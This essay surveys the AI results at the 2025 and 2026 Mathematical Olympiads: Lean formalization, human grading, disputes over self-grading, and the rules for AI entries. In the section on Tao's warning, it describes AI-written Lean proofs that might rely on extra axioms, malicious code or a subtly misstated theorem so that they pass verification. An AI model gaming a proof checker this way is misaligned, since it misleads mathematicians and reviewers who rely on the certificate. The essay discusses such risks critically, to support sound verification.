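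These examples suggest that experienced Lean users are right to worry more about statements than about the kernel. They do not give an error rate, since they come from different kinds of work and Harmonic did not count its corrections to MiniF2F. In the discussion that Rute started in December 2025, Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Timothy Chow added that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint. The formal statement of an Olympiad problem is much easier to check, because the problem's wording is public and fixed, its terms are elementary, and thousands of people know what the answer should be.

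### Tao's warning and the checks now advised

In February 2026, Tao gave a more general warning about AI-written Lean proofs. The organizers of First Proof, a set of ten research problems posed as a challenge to AI, were about to publish their solutions, and Tao expected many claims of AI-generated proofs, some of them dubious. He wrote that Lean could provide "extremely high confidence" in a proof when used correctly, but that the certificate could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI had written the Lean without expert supervision. The proof might rely on extra axioms or malicious code, or the statement might contain a subtle error that made it provable on a technicality. He thought the risk of such an error was particularly high when an AI had also written the statement.

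A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem is a more serious concern for the AI proofs of 2026 than for Aristotle's Olympiad solutions, whose statements were written by people. A research theorem may also depend on definitions that are new to Lean, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, proposed finding every definition that the main theorem's statement depends on, then copying the theorem and those definitions into a separate template for a person to read. This template can now serve as the challenge file for comparator.

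Reading the definitions is harder to standardize. For a new definition, Rute suggested proving a few simple theorems that only the intended concept would satisfy, much as programmers write tests for their code. An AI could supply the proofs, but a person would still have to judge whether the tests were right. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard divides the work similarly. New problems go through careful review before they enter the benchmark, while solutions only have to pass comparator.

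## The case for natural-language proofs, their grading, and how commentators compared the results

If a model works in English, nobody can mistranslate the problem. OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think read the six problems as the contestants did. For the five they solved, they found any value the problem asked for and, within the contest's time limit, wrote arguments that a trained reader could follow. In 2024, Luong and Lockhart recall, experts had to translate the problems for DeepMind's systems and then translate the finished proofs back, but Gemini needed neither translation.

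In posts that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's Noam Brown contrasts the Olympiad with the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A computer can mark an AIME answer instantly, so it is easy to reward a model in training for each right one. An Olympiad proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade. Brown said OpenAI had found techniques that make language models much better at such hard-to-verify tasks. If he is right, similar training might help in fields that have no equivalent of Lean. He also said OpenAI had not built the model specifically for the IMO, and gave its focus on general reasoning as the reason for declining the IMO's offer of a Lean version.

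That is probably the best argument for the natural-language approach, but outsiders could not test it because OpenAI published only the proofs, not the method. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant took Brown to mean other fields where checking is possible but difficult, and expected proofs of open conjectures within months if the techniques carried over easily to research. Andy Jiang said he would happily believe that the method wasn't specific to the IMO if OpenAI published a paper on it. OpenAI made its large release of research results in October 2026, and by then it was supplying Lean versions of many proofs.

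Epoch AI offered some independent support for Brown's argument. No program can check an English proof, but mathematicians have well-developed standards for what counts as one. The models had a single submission for each problem and met those standards five times out of five. Epoch considered this reliability the real accomplishment.

### How coordinators mark a proof

Evan Chen, the coordinator who writes as vEnhance, explains that coordinators first try the problem themselves, then write the marking scheme before seeing any scripts, so they have to guess what contestants will do. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, Chen's team could show that every optimal strategy had to fit a narrow pattern. Only two of the scheme's items, worth a point each, mattered for almost all the scripts, and most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7.

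In 2025 Chen marked Problem 3, on bonza functions. Nearly all the correct solutions reached the same milestones, and the marking scheme gave points for these. The scheme was harsh, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain to tell a team's leader, "yes, it's really this strict".

The scheme still missed some cases. One student's example of a bonza function was right except that it had f(2) = 8, which is impossible because setting a = b = 2 in the definition shows that f(2) must divide 2² = 4. Other scripts made a small, fixable mistake in counting factors of 2, which made the value of c too low. Lean would reject both arguments. A coordinator has to decide how many points each deserves and then treat every other script with the same mistake in the same way, and Chen's table alone had about a hundred scripts.

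Small differences in wording matter too. Chen notes that a student might state a result for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes, or for all odd primes. OpenAI's solution to Problem 3, which Epoch AI quotes in part, depends on that distinction. One step shows that, unless f(n) = n for every n, no odd prime r divides any value of f:

1. Setting a = n and b = r in the definition shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − f(r)^f(n).
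2. The proof has already established that f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r, so f(n) divides rⁿ − 1.
3. If r divided f(n), it would also divide rⁿ − 1. But r divides rⁿ, so it cannot divide the number just below it.

The model had established f(r) = 1 for all odd primes r, so the logic of this step is complete, although it ends in poor English: "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." If the model had established this only for large primes, the argument would not rule out r = 3, and a coordinator would have to decide how many points to deduct for the gap.

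### Who graded the AI proofs

Three former medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs separately and had to agree on the score, which is a reasonable safeguard against one grader's mistake. But OpenAI chose them, and they worked without the IMO's confidential marking scheme or a problem captain to settle hard cases. Kevin Buzzard objected to companies grading their own work, and OpenAI is the clearest example. OpenAI partly answered this objection by publishing the proofs, which anyone competent can regrade.

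A milder version of the same complaint applies to Harmonic. Anyone with Lean can recheck its files, but Harmonic's staff wrote the formal statements and the company decided what to call "formally verified". No IMO coordinator scored Aristotle's solutions either. Its score of 35 is based on the assumption that a complete Lean proof of a faithful formal statement would earn seven points, which seems fair.

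DeepMind had the strongest endorsement. Luong and Lockhart quote Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming the score of 35 and calling the solutions "astonishing in many respects". He said the IMO's graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind's system was the first AI to be officially graded at gold level.

Two people who graded at the contest were sceptical of such claims. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, describes employees of an AI company approaching graders with laptops at the dinner. It calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from marking through channels that the leaders of the problem setting and coordination have endorsed. A coordinator gave a similar account online of company representatives carrying laptops around the closing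 party, and listed what on-the-spot marking leaves out, including the confidential schemes, the team leaders' input, and the discussions that keep marks consistent.

Neither grader named the company, so these accounts don't show that DeepMind obtained its score this way. Dolinar's confirmation is better evidence that the IMO stood behind the result. However, DeepMind said in its announcement only that coordinators used the same criteria as for students. It didn't say how many coordinators read each proof or whether there was anything like a coordination meeting.

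Dolinar praised the proofs but also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, computing power or human involvement. The two statements are compatible because the coordinators could judge the written proofs without knowing how they were produced. According to SpaceDaily, the IMO described the companies as having "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems.

### Whether the proofs were correct and worth 35 points

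Much of the argument in July 2025 conflated three questions: whether the proofs were correct, whether the IMO would have given them 35 points, and how the companies had produced them. Readers could check the proofs themselves, and those who did mostly agreed that they were correct. Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the five solutions from either company. One reader who went through Problems 1, 4 and 5 in an online discussion expected both companies' solutions to get full marks, although OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 had a long stretch that made no progress.

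In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also judged both sets of solutions correct, but thought DeepMind's were much better written. The clearest difference was in the geometry question, Problem 2. Gemini gave a classical argument that Euclid might have used, while OpenAI's model turned the diagram into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. OpenAI's solutions to Problems 1 and 4 were also longer and less well organized than Gemini's. Marcus and Davis did not think OpenAI should lose points for style, since Olympiad graders accept a lot of untidy work from students.

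A score of 35 is therefore very likely right for both. A complete proof earns seven points under any sensible marking scheme, so OpenAI's lack of the official one would matter only if its proofs had gaps. Human grading still gives weaker assurance than a check by Lean's kernel, because several careful readers can miss the same gap. But these graders had short problems with known solutions, which are about the best conditions for human checking.

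How the companies produced the proofs is much less clear. Marcus and Davis wrote that Deep Think ran under the IMO's supervision, which is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's statement that the IMO couldn't verify human involvement. They also wrote that OpenAI had not said whether its model worked under contest conditions, but Alexander Wei said in his announcement that it did. They raised good open questions about how the companies had trained the systems, what each problem had cost and whether the methods would work outside mathematics.

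Results with public models suggest that a model's score may depend as much on the prompts and repeated attempts around it as on the model itself. The testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points out of 42, too few for a bronze medal. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang used carefully designed prompts to make the same model check and revise its own solutions, and got correct answers to the five problems that the companies' models had solved. Their first report included specific hints for two of the problems, as Marcus and Davis pointed out, but they later reported gold with any of three leading models.

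### How commentators compared the results

In a statement that Marcus and Davis quote, Terence Tao warned against comparing AI systems with one another, or with the contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen a controlled test method. He would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

Marcus and Davis read this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's result. The objection applies equally to Harmonic, which chose its own test conditions and explained its method in detail only afterwards. It applies only partly to DeepMind, because outsiders graded its proofs but did not set or supervise its test conditions.

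AI systems often generate many solutions, grade them and submit the best. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl compared this to several students working separately and then choosing one solution to hand in, which would probably raise human scores as well. Aristotle had an even greater advantage of this kind, because its search made huge numbers of attempts and Lean reliably identified the ones that failed.

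That matters for a comparison with students, but not for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. A valid Lean proof is equally valid after one attempt or a million. Riehl therefore preferred formal proofs, and wrote that she would never trust a language model's proof that she couldn't verify herself. In her experience, chatbots tended to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model she had asked made the same mistake about an advanced topic in her field, category theory. Her examples come from 2025 models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a system that wrote five sound Olympiad proofs will also write sound research proofs.

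Epoch AI questioned the exam more than the test conditions. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, Problems 1 to 5 rated between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US Olympiad, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve Problem 3 when allowed four attempts. With no problems rated between 25 and 50, the exam could not show much about how far the new models had advanced.

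This criticism applies fully to Aristotle. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty, so neither Harmonic nor the makers of the language models could claim to have solved a harder one. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof might reveal nothing if the problems happened to be solvable by brute force.

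The AI solutions to Problem 1 replaced a short geometric argument with algebra. When there are at least four lines, one must cover a side of the triangle of points. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, so it is enough to study three lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence. Both language models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Aristotle's proof also used algebra.

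Chen thought comparisons between human and computer medals were "more distracting than helpful", and advised readers to try the problems instead. Buzzard doubted that Olympiad results meant much for research. He recalled arriving at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal and being in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. He also expressed doubt about AI and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, but the hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. Marcus and Davis had called a prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy", and their dismissal now looks far too confident. Buzzard could still have been right that solving the 2025 problems showed little about research, even if he underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

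### The 2026 Olympiad

At the next Olympiad, in Shanghai, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) reported perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 contestants scored as high. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies received the problems after the contestants took the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in its family and that the company planned to release it openly.

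A system that writes formal proofs reached the same score, though the IMO did not grade it. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems and reported 42 points for each, as GMA Network also noted. One was AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, which writes its proofs in Lean, so Lean checked all six solutions. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) had already reported Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university contest, eight of them within the exam time. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver translates problems into Lean itself. Aristotle needed people to do this, and someone still has to check that AxiomProver's translation matches the original problem.

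The reported rules for companies that took part officially corrected several faults of 2025 by setting a shared deadline and preventing companies from choosing their own graders. The timing of announcements also improved a little. Huawei announced its score two days after the closing ceremony, whereas OpenAI had waited less than an hour in 2025.

It is harder to say whether the rules would satisfy Tao, because the published details come mainly from RedNote. The news page of the International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) covers the opening and closing ceremonies and OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT subscriptions to gold medallists, but its items from mid-May to late July include nothing on AI results or the rules for AI entries. The press reports don't specify the time limit, any cap on computing power, how the organizers enforced the ban on human help, or whether a company had to publish a poor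 score.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI, 2026), another contest for school students, has gone further by publishing rules for its own AI track. It requires companies to preregister their representatives, ranks the models separately from the students, and publishes the submitted reports. Awards go only to open-weight, publicly accessible models whose results the jury can reproduce, which would have ruled out OpenAI's experimental model of 2025.
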